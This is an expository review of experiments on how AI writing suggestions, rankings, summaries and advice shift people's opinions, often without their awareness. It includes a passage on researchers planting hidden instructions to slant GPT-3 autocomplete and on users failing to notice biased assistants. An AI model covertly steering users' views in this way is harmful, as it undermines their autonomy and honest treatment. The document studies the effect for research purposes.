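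A later attempt to repeat the finding failed. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge first tested 230 people, some of whom the researchers had made thirsty, and found hints that a flashed drink brand affected their choices. In the next experiment, the researchers made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, which should have made an effect most likely to appear, but the flashed name did not affect what they chose. The earlier hints may well have been due to chance.

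Any such effect is likely to be small. A flashed brand name can at most make that brand come to mind a little more readily, which matters only if a person already wants a drink and has no firm favourite. The effect also has to last until the person chooses, and a shopper usually sees an advertisement hours or days before buying anything, and sees many other brands in between. Shanks and Newell accept that some careful experiments appear to show genuine subliminal effects, but want them tested over much longer intervals than "a few tens of milliseconds". A sentence suggested in grey text is a much stronger cue, since people can read it and accept it word for word.

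### The sceptics' case

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have greatly exaggerated how much influences outside awareness shape decisions. They treat awareness as something a person can report, and they set four requirements for asking about it. The answers should not depend on factors that do not affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter. The questions should concern only information relevant to the decision. They should be asked during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, and they should provide the same cues that people had when they decided. If a question does not meet these requirements, a participant's failure to report an influence is weak evidence that they were unaware of it.

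Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment fails because the researchers asked shoppers about the wrong thing. Shoppers tend to inspect the items from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair when it is no worse, they will end up with the pair on the far right. Quality will be their real reason, even though they are mistaken about it, and position will matter only because it determines the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to somebody who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

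They distinguish more generally between the reason on which a person acts and the earlier events that gave her that reason. Someone who orders spinach because she thinks it's healthy may have forgotten that her mother told her so, but she knows why she ordered it. By this standard, the woman who opposes the congestion charge because it hurts shops has a conscious reason, even if she got it from the grey text. The influence is still covert if she doesn't recognise its source. The sceptics' argument doesn't address much of what worries people about AI suggestions, because an assistant can influence users entirely through reasons they can state.

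Their criticism is most damaging to research on priming, in which a cue activates a related idea and so affects what people do next. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. Only 1 of 19 participants in a follow-up showed awareness of a link between the words and old age. But the follow-up included many irrelevant questions, and the researchers reported no comparison with people who had read neutral words. When another team asked people to pick the matching category from four pictures, those who had read the words about old age showed more awareness. Three teams failed to reproduce the slower walking. However, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) pooled 133 studies of word primes and found an average effect on behaviour of about a third of a standard deviation. Such an average can be too high if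 researchers tend to publish only their successes, although the team found little sign of that.

A different problem in subliminal experiments is establishing that nobody saw the cue. Researchers usually flash it again at the end and ask people to identify it. This task is so hard that people may give up, which makes them appear to have seen less than they did. In an experiment that Newell and Shanks describe, mixing in some easy trials kept people motivated, and they identified more of the faint cues.

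Newell and Shanks also point to evidence that people know a fair amount about how they decide. In one study, family doctors decided whether to prescribe a drug to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to age, cholesterol and other factors, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own practice. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but about half of the doctors still failed to recognise their own way of deciding.

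The article drew many replies. The philosopher Louise Antony supported its criticism of the stockings experiment and added that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the identical pairs. Any reason they gave was bound to be wrong, so their mistakes may reveal little about people who do have reasons. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) disagreed with the article in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, citing experiments on sorting objects into categories in which people who could state the rule behaved strikingly differently from people who could not. Shanks and Newell conceded that this was impressive evidence for unconscious influence, though it relied on what people reported afterwards.

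### Which findings survive the criticism

Researchers established the effects of anchoring, framing and Loftus and Palmer's verbs by comparing randomly assigned groups, so the evidence for these influences holds even if a test of awareness is weak. That people were unaware of the influence is a separate claim. Loftus and Palmer's experiments offer no direct evidence for it, because they did not test whether participants noticed the verb's effect.

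The evidence is better for anchoring. Wilson and colleagues asked people directly about the anchor soon after the estimate and let them answer on a scale. Students who said the anchor had no effect on them still estimated 365 physicians on average, compared with 219 among those who saw no anchor. These students were not a random group. People with higher estimates tended to report more influence, so those who reported none were probably less influenced than most, which probably makes the result stronger.

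The evidence for choice blindness also stands up well, because participants are holding the swapped photograph and are asked about it within seconds. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness, so the researchers questioned them again at the end. Antony's objection has some force for faces that people like about equally, but less for moral and political questions, on which most people do have reasons. However, participants miss a change to the record of their choice, and the experiment with faces does not show whether they knew why they had made the original choice.

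The stockings experiment is not sound evidence that people are unaware of the reasons for their choices, and it is doubtful that words about old age make people walk more slowly at all. The drink-brand result needs a successful replication before anyone relies on it.

In his reply to Newell and Shanks, Robin Hogarth raised a problem with how researchers interpret a denial of influence. A couple at a romantic dinner may deny that the dim lighting affected how they behaved, while an experimenter who has compared dim restaurants with bright ones can see that it did. The couple experienced only one level of lighting, so they had no evidence of how they would have behaved under another. Most people who use an AI assistant are in the same position, because they see one set of suggestions and never learn what they would have thought after a different set.

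## Experiments on writing with AI suggestions

Experimenters test how suggestions affect writers by giving different people different suggestions as they write about the same topic. They have mostly used autocomplete, which supplied the grey text in the email about the congestion charge.

### How autocomplete works on a writer

Autocomplete software proposes the next words based on what a person has typed. She can accept them, edit them or keep typing. If she accepts them, nothing in the finished text shows which words came from the software, and readers will take all of it as her opinion.

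Jakesch and colleagues built such an assistant for their experiment on social media. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the software used GPT-3 to continue the text, and a suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the pause. The suggestion was at least two sentences long and appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing. Each press of the tab key accepted one word.

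Suggestions tend to arrive when people pause, which is often when they are working out what to say. For *Reactive Writers*, researchers interviewed 19 people who had used an assistant like this and showed them replays of their own sessions. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. They did not need to agree strongly to accept it. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Two others read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing tab before reading to the end of the sentence.

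Participants often edited the suggestions they accepted, but they usually changed the style and kept the point. Some who rejected a suggestion still wrote about its topic to argue against it. Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered. One cited having rejected some suggestions as evidence that the assistant had not influenced them.

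The same researchers analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions. If they saw at least one suggestion on a topic, their odds of writing about it (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't) were about four times as high. Their odds of mentioning the topic in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

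Some of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun. A person who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that the suggestions influenced the writers. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

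### From restaurant reviews to opinions

In an early experiment, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had 38 people each write four restaurant reviews on their phones, using a keyboard that suggested whole phrases (*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, 2018). The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. To create this slant, the software generated 400 candidate phrases and replaced the most likely ones with more positive or more negative ones, as long as the replacement was at least 36% as likely in that context.

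Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one, a gap about three quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly. Participants also rated each restaurant before and after writing. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and 0.1 with the negative one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The keyboard therefore changed the reviews, but there is no clear sign that it changed what people thought of the restaurants. They had eaten there and presumably knew whether they liked the place, and 38 participants are too few to detect a small shift.

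The team also found an unintended positive slant in a system's suggestions, even though they had trained it on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars. Judges found the phrases it suggested at the beginnings of sentences more positive than the reviewers' actual words in 164 of 263 comparisons. Single-word suggestions showed no clear slant. The same researchers later found, in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, that people who captioned images with suggestions wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted.

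Jakesch's team tested whether suggestions can also change people's opinions. To slant the suggestions, they placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text that told GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when participants argued firmly for the other side, the suggestions began to support their view, so the team inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

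People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, in which case they argued that social media is good in about 44% of their sentences.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish the job, and haste explains part of the result. The assistant shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But participants typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

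The effect on opinions was smaller than the effect on writing. The posts shifted by half a standard deviation, while answers to the later survey shifted by 0.22 of a standard deviation with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, so the slant must have caused the shifts, not just the use of an assistant.

### The 2026 experiments

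In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more topics and tested warnings. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the design and quotes lead researcher Sterling Williams-Ceci in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

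In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group had an autocomplete assistant, running on GPT-3.5, whose suggestions were about 24 words long and favoured testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to help hide the study's purpose.

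On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The fixed list influenced people less than the assistant did.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on memory as in 2023. Compared with those earlier answers, attitudes moved toward the assistant's side, but not in the control group.

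Most participants noticed neither the assistant's slant nor its effect on them. A majority called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. As in 2023, the question about balance combined "reasonable" and "balanced". The question about influence is clearer, and the measured shift contradicts participants' answers, at least for the group as a whole.

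Some participants in the second experiment learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, who had expected a warning to help because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, though. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly among a control group, an unwarned group and the two informed groups, each had about 274 members. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a warning that removes most of the shift, but not one that removes a fifth of it.

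People who had read the warning knew about the slant but could still fail to see its effect on themselves. A writer who knows that a tool is biased still doesn't know which of her own thoughts to correct, or by how much. Wilson's students had a similar problem with anchors in the 1990s, and their estimates stayed far too high even after an accurate warning. A warned writer may also look for false or extreme claims and find none, because most of the suggestions are sensible points from one side of a debate.

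Tests of disclosure with other kinds of AI have had mixed results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. A warning of political bias did make a chatbot less persuasive in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In a writing experiment, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 participants a chart of the AI's supposed values beforehand. These participants took on average 20% less of their text from the AI, though writers who use less of an AI's text may still adopt its ideas.

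### What could explain the shift

The simplest explanation, that people changed their minds because they learned something from the suggestions, seems incomplete. Someone who had never heard a good argument for standardised tests might be persuaded by reading one on the screen. But the group with the fixed list also read the model's arguments, and their views changed less.

Information may still account for part of the shift. People can change their attitudes just by reading a one-sided text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary among mock search results reported attitudes closer to its stance than people who saw no summary. Timing may also matter, because people given the list saw it all at once, before they needed it, while people using the assistant saw suggestions one at a time, when they were looking for something to say,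 and may have read them more closely. A stricter comparison would show people the same suggestions at the same moments but give them no way to accept them.

Jakesch and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that the assistant changed people's opinions by informing them. If arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have leaned further toward the assistant's side as they went on, but the lean was about the same from the first sentence to the last. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a sentence can lean that way when the writer has accepted the assistant's suggested words, so the posts do not show when the writer's opinion changed.

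Williams-Ceci's team favours self-persuasion as the explanation, in which people come to believe something because they have argued for it themselves. According to self-perception theory, people infer their opinions from their behaviour, so if the woman with the email assistant was undecided about the congestion charge, writing that it will hurt shops would lead her to conclude that she is against it. If she had been in favour, cognitive dissonance could have the same result, because the conflict between her belief and her email would be uncomfortable and she could resolve it by changing her belief. A third account, biased scanning, requires no such reasoning. Writing about the shops makes them come to mind more easily, so when her neighbour asks about the charge, she thinks of them before she thinks of the buses.

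Self-persuasion could explain the difference between the assistant and the fixed list, since people put the assistant's arguments in their own essays. It also fits the 2018 experiment on altered political answers, in which attitudes shifted more among people who had given arguments for the altered answers. The interviews suggest how it could work even when people type most of the text themselves, since participants often supported a suggested point with an example from their own lives.

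One result seems to contradict the self-persuasion explanation. About 30% of the people with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and according to Dolan their attitudes shifted as well. Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean only that the average shifted with these people included, which could happen even if their own attitudes did not change. If their attitudes did shift, reading the suggestions would matter more than accepting them. Self-persuasion would still be possible, because a suggestion that a writer rejects can change what she goes on to write.

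The explanation after the task can help to choose between the accounts, although the experiments were not designed for that. A woman who infers her opinion from her email should trust the email less once she learns that the assistant was biased. Learning this should also ease dissonance, since it gives her an outside reason for what she wrote. Yet people who heard about the bias afterwards had shifted just as much. Biased scanning fits this result better, because the shops still come to mind even when she knows why. But the evidence is indirect, because if she remembers typing most of the email herself, she may not think that the assistant's bias has anything to do with it.

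The assistant may also leave people less time to think of objections. One interviewee said that a suggestion had turned their thoughts toward the drawbacks of social media and that they "started thinking less about the pros". In the 2023 experiment, suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. Based on when people in the control group paused, the researchers estimated that suggestions would have been visible to them for 72 seconds, so reading suggestions took up at least about 37 seconds that writers could have spent on their own ideas. The results for the fixed list are consistent with this explanation, because its readers could write afterwards without interruption. The warning did not help, which is evidence against the version in which people fail to think of objections only because they trust the assistant. But a warning would not help people who had no quiet moment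 to think. Neither 2026 experiment tested the explanation directly, which would require counting the objections people can think of after each kind of task.

Finally, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Arnold and his colleagues considered this the most serious threat to their own experiment, and they called the suggested phrases "shortcuts" so that nobody would take them as instructions. The later studies separated the opinion question from the writing task or hid it among other topics. People who read the fixed list of arguments for standardised testing also shifted less than people who wrote with autocomplete. If they had been trying to please the researchers, they should have shifted at least as much, because the researchers' interest is at least as obvious from a list of arguments. The warning should also have made the purpose more obvious, but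 it neither increased nor reduced the shift, although participants who wanted to please and participants who resisted could have cancelled each other out.

The fixed list therefore provides the most evidence against new information as an explanation, and some evidence against the wish to please. It cannot distinguish self-persuasion from a lack of time for objections, and both may contribute.

### How far the results reach

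Participants in these experiments used the assistant in a single session, and many were paid. Jakesch's team paid $1.50 for about six minutes of work on a post that no one was expecting. A person who writes to a colleague under her own name has more at stake. She may check the suggestions more carefully, which could make the effect smaller than in the experiments, or feel more committed to what she has written, which could make it larger.

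The slant was also stronger than an ordinary product's is likely to be. Jakesch and colleagues made theirs strong on purpose, to find out what such a model could do. Arnold's supposedly balanced keyboard shows that a slant can arise unintentionally, but no experiment described here measures how much such a mild slant changes opinions on public issues. It may have little effect in one session, but people use these tools every day. The effects of repeated exposure could add up, or people could get used to the suggestions and stop reading them. The experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

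It is also not known how long the shift lasts. All the experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing. The second experiment of 2026 also measured them weeks before, but not weeks after. Jakesch's team thought that the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from conversations with a chatbot. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, people discussed legal kidney markets and free trade with GPT-3.5, and most of the changes in their attitudes were still there a week later. However, chatbot users know that they are hearing a case for something, and they do not present the chatbot's words as their own.

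Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies. The second study repeats the main finding with new topics and different models, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance, but no independent team seems to have replicated the 2026 experiments yet. The most useful replication would ask for people's opinions again a month later and would include a group with an unslanted assistant, to measure how often people report a slant that isn't there.

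## Experiments on numbers, rankings and summaries produced by machines

Much of what AI systems supply looks like plain information, such as an estimate, an ordered list of web pages or an account of an event. This information can change a person's judgment even if nobody is arguing for anything. Sometimes it should, so experimenters have to distinguish sensible uses of the information from mistakes.

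### When it is right to move toward a machine's number

Suppose a woman guesses that a congestion charge will keep 100 cars an hour off her street, and an AI system estimates 140. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, so that her error says nothing about the system's, her best estimate is now 120. More generally, the weight she should give the AI's number depends on the typical size of each error, σ:

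weight on the AI = σ²(hers) / (σ²(hers) + σ²(AI's))

If the AI's typical error is half as large as hers, the weight is 4/5 and she should move to 132. Only the part of her movement that exceeds what the AI's accuracy justifies is a mistake. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, any movement toward the number was a mistake because the number carried no information.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) has a way to separate the two. It uses a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

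index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

The paper calculates this index once for informative numbers and once for irrelevant ones, then subtracts the second result from the first. It tests language models, but the method would also work with people. In an invented example, people see either 50 or 200 before making an estimate. When the number comes from a good source, their average estimates are 80 and 160, which gives an index of about 0.5. When it comes from a lottery, the averages are 95 and 109, and the index is about 0.1. The 0.1 measures pure anchoring, and the difference of about 0.4 measures how well people tell a useful number from a useless one.

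The assumption of independent errors can also fail, because numbers in a prompt can pull a language model's estimates toward them. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites experiments that found this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even with uninformative numbers, and *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) investigates how it happens. If a woman types her guess of 100 into the question, the AI might answer 130 instead of 140. Averaging the two would then give her 115, which partly counts her own guess twice, and the closer agreement might make her too confident.

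It is hard to say how strong this pull is in general. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and outlier rules to make 2,430 versions of one anchoring test. The aim was to show that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

### Anchoring to an AI's prediction

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people depend less on an AI's answer when they have more time. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class, based on ten facts such as absences and past failures. Each participant then made 36 predictions with the AI's prediction on the screen. In eight of these trials, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of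 the time when they had 25 seconds. In the other trials, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit.

This fits the idea that people start from an anchor and stop adjusting too soon, though other tests of time pressure have given that idea little support. The evidence here is also weak. The estimated effect of each extra second was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

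It is also unclear whether the participants were making a mistake. Rastogi and colleagues model a person's belief in an answer as proportional to

(fit with the facts)^α × (fit with the AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

A rational person has exponents of 1, and anchoring means that β is greater than 1. But the researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58.3% of the predictions shown in the test were correct. Suppose the facts make a participant think that a student is twice as likely to pass as to fail, and the AI predicts failure. If she believes the 85% figure, the odds of a pass fall to 2 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.35, so she should predict failure too. With the true accuracy, the odds would be 2 × 0.417/0.583, or about 1.43, so she should still predict a pass. Calculating her β from the true accuracy would give about 5, even though her only error was to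 believe the figure the researchers gave her.

More time also lets people learn more from the facts, so even a perfectly rational participant would reject more wrong predictions after 25 seconds than after 10. Every test trial showed the AI's prediction on the screen, so the experiment does not show how people would have answered without it.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with an explanation of the AI's confidence, this schedule helped people reject wrong low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was about the same as under other schedules.

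### Search rankings

A search engine can influence opinion through the order in which it lists pages, because people mostly read the ones at the top. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in five experiments published in 2015, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the United States Senate. In the first, 102 Americans read short descriptions of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, two candidates from an Australian election, and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and voted again. The search engine listed pages favouring Gillard first for one group and pages favouring Abbott first for another, while a control group saw the two kinds alternate. All three groups could open the same 30 pages.

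The researchers measured the effect as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people in the biased groups combined who would vote for the candidate their ranking favoured. Before the search, 8 people in the Gillard group chose Gillard and 23 in the Abbott group chose Abbott, a total of 31. Afterwards the numbers were 22 and 24, a total of 46, which is an increase of 15/31, or 48.4%.

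In later experiments the researchers disguised the slant by moving one page that favoured the other candidate into fourth or third place.

| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| US, opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| US, opposing page in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| US, online, opposing page in third place | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
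| India, during the 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

These percentages are easy to misread. In *Watching the watchers*, an article for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, Zweig objects that the measure adds up shifts toward rival candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. With three candidates, the total can exceed 100%. If each candidate starts with 200 of the 600 votes in each of three groups, and each group's favoured candidate rises to 420, the measure divides their combined gain of 660 votes by their combined starting total of 600, which gives 110%. In the Indian experiment, which had three candidates and no control group, the favoured candidate gained 2% to 4% of all voters in the group.

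In the large online experiment in the US, comparing the groups after the search gives a fairer measure. Gillard had 69.9% of the votes in the group whose ranking favoured her, 53.9% in the control group and 32.6% in the group whose ranking favoured Abbott. The biased rankings shifted the vote by about 16 percentage points towards Gillard and 21 towards Abbott, a large effect among people who knew almost nothing about the candidates.

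The article's best-known claims are that rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more", and by up to 80% in some groups. The Indian experiment reached 19.8% only after the researchers left out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which was bound to make the effect look bigger. The 80% figure came from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. As Zweig points out, anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an extreme result by chance.

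The last column of the table probably overstates how many people missed the bias. The researchers counted people as aware only if they ticked a box to say that something about the rankings had bothered them and then wrote a comment that showed they had seen the bias. Anyone who noticed the bias but did not mind it counts as unaware.

In the online experiment, vote manipulation power was 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search engines so much that they treat a visible bias as a recommendation. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the people who noticed the bias were not a random group.

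In *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (The Daily Beast, 2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung accept that the effect exists, because all 60 comparisons in the five experiments went in the predicted direction. They doubt that it is strong evidence about voting. The researchers asked people for their opinion, had them search and asked again, so participants could reasonably think they were supposed to respond to what they had just read. The rankings were also more one-sided than those of a real search engine.

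Later experiments by overlapping teams found similar effects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested 3,600 people in 39 countries and reported a shift of 39.0%. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, studied opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, rather than elections. They included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. In the 2016 experiment on AI, the number of people who held the favoured view rose from 124 to 155. The paper reports this rise as 25.0%, but the share of the 246 people in the two biased groups who held that view rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers did not disguise the slant, and 38.2% of the people in these groups noticed it.

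People increasingly get a single answer instead of a list of results. Epstein (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, describes three experiments with 1,736 people on answer boxes above search results and on a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and calls the effect a powerful new form of influence. Someone who distrusts a single answer has to think of another question to find opposing views, which she might have found in a list by scrolling down.

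### Summaries of historical events

The search experiments used rankings that researchers had deliberately slanted. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an AI's ordinary output also influences people. Their 1,912 participants read about two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the researchers had instructed to write as a historian and teacher (the default version) or from a liberal or conservative point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

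Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

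The default summaries have a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference.

The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, whom it moved 0.17 points to the right. The default version had no significant effect in any group. The groups' smaller size, which makes results less precise, could explain this, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. That is hard to reconcile with the default summaries' effect on the average reader, because the average could hardly have moved if no group had. The result for the default summaries therefore needs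 a replication with more readers.

Even if the difference holds up, it doesn't show that GPT-4o was slanted and Wikipedia was neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) mentions that Wikipedia has been accused of liberal bias, and comparing two texts cannot show which is nearer the middle. The summaries may also have differed in clarity. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles, and readers who better understand why workers went on strike may sympathise with them more. The comparison between the liberal and conservative versions is easier to interpret because GPT-4o wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, which shows that framing alone can change opinions when the facts are accurate.

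The default version's lean seems to have been unintended. Shu and colleagues found the same lean in GPT-4o's summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots, and it remained when they dropped the instruction to write as a historian. Other models may lean differently. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, differs from Wikipedia in political leaning, according to a study that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*.

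The article reports no measure of whether readers noticed a slant, so it is evidence that default summaries can influence people, but not that the influence went unnoticed.

### Absorbing a machine's bias

An AI can also influence judgments that people make before they see its answer. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task in which people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. A first group of 50 people called 53% of the arrays sad, and an algorithm trained on their answers called 65% sad. The algorithm exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias toward "sad", it reproduced that bias, but when they trained it on random labels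 with the same bias, it called every array sad.

Another 50 people then did the task with this algorithm. In each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's answer in each trial became steadily more biased. They called 51% of the arrays sad in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

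Both the answers and their label had an effect. The share of "sad" answers rose only to 55% when the researchers presented the algorithm as another person, and to about 55% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

A second experiment tested whether people knew how much an algorithm had influenced them. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one that was 25 points too high on average, and a noisy one. Their own estimates averaged 0.6 points too high before they had worked with any algorithm, and about 2.7 points too high with the biased one. With the accurate algorithm, their typical error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, people's overestimates averaged 5 points and grew from block to block.

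The accurate and biased algorithms influenced participants equally, relative to how much people's answers normally varied, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more. They underestimated the biased algorithm's effect relative to the accurate one's, but this doesn't show that they thought it had none.

The researchers acknowledge that such learning may be rational. If a person believes a machine is better at a task and sees that its answers are consistently higher than hers, she has some reason to raise her own. Her answers become less accurate because the machine is wrong, and the task gives her little chance to find that out.

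To test a real product, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of them showed White men. They had 100 people choose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures. The share who chose a White man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

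These experiments tested only one round of the feedback loop, from people to a machine and on to other people. To find out whether the bias keeps growing, researchers would have to train a new algorithm on the second group's answers and repeat the process.

### Moral advice

People can adopt an adviser's position as their own after a single exchange. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022 when asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answers contradicted one another, so the researchers kept three in favour and three against. Each participant read one answer and then judged a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person; in the other, someone can push a stranger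 off a bridge to stop it.

The advice affected judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect on participants who knew it came from ChatGPT as on those who believed it came from a moral adviser.

Afterwards, 80% said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This figure does not prove them wrong, because advice that changed one judgment in five would leave 80% unchanged. Their answers about what they would have decided on their own are better evidence that they misjudged its influence. Because people were assigned advice at random, these answers should have been similar on average across the groups. Yet people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say that they would have favoured it anyway. For ChatGPT's advice, this gap was about as large as the gap in the actual judgments.

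The main weakness is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited. They had decided in advance to exclude everyone who could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. But they asked about this after people had read the advice, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. We can also learn little from the results about people who skim.

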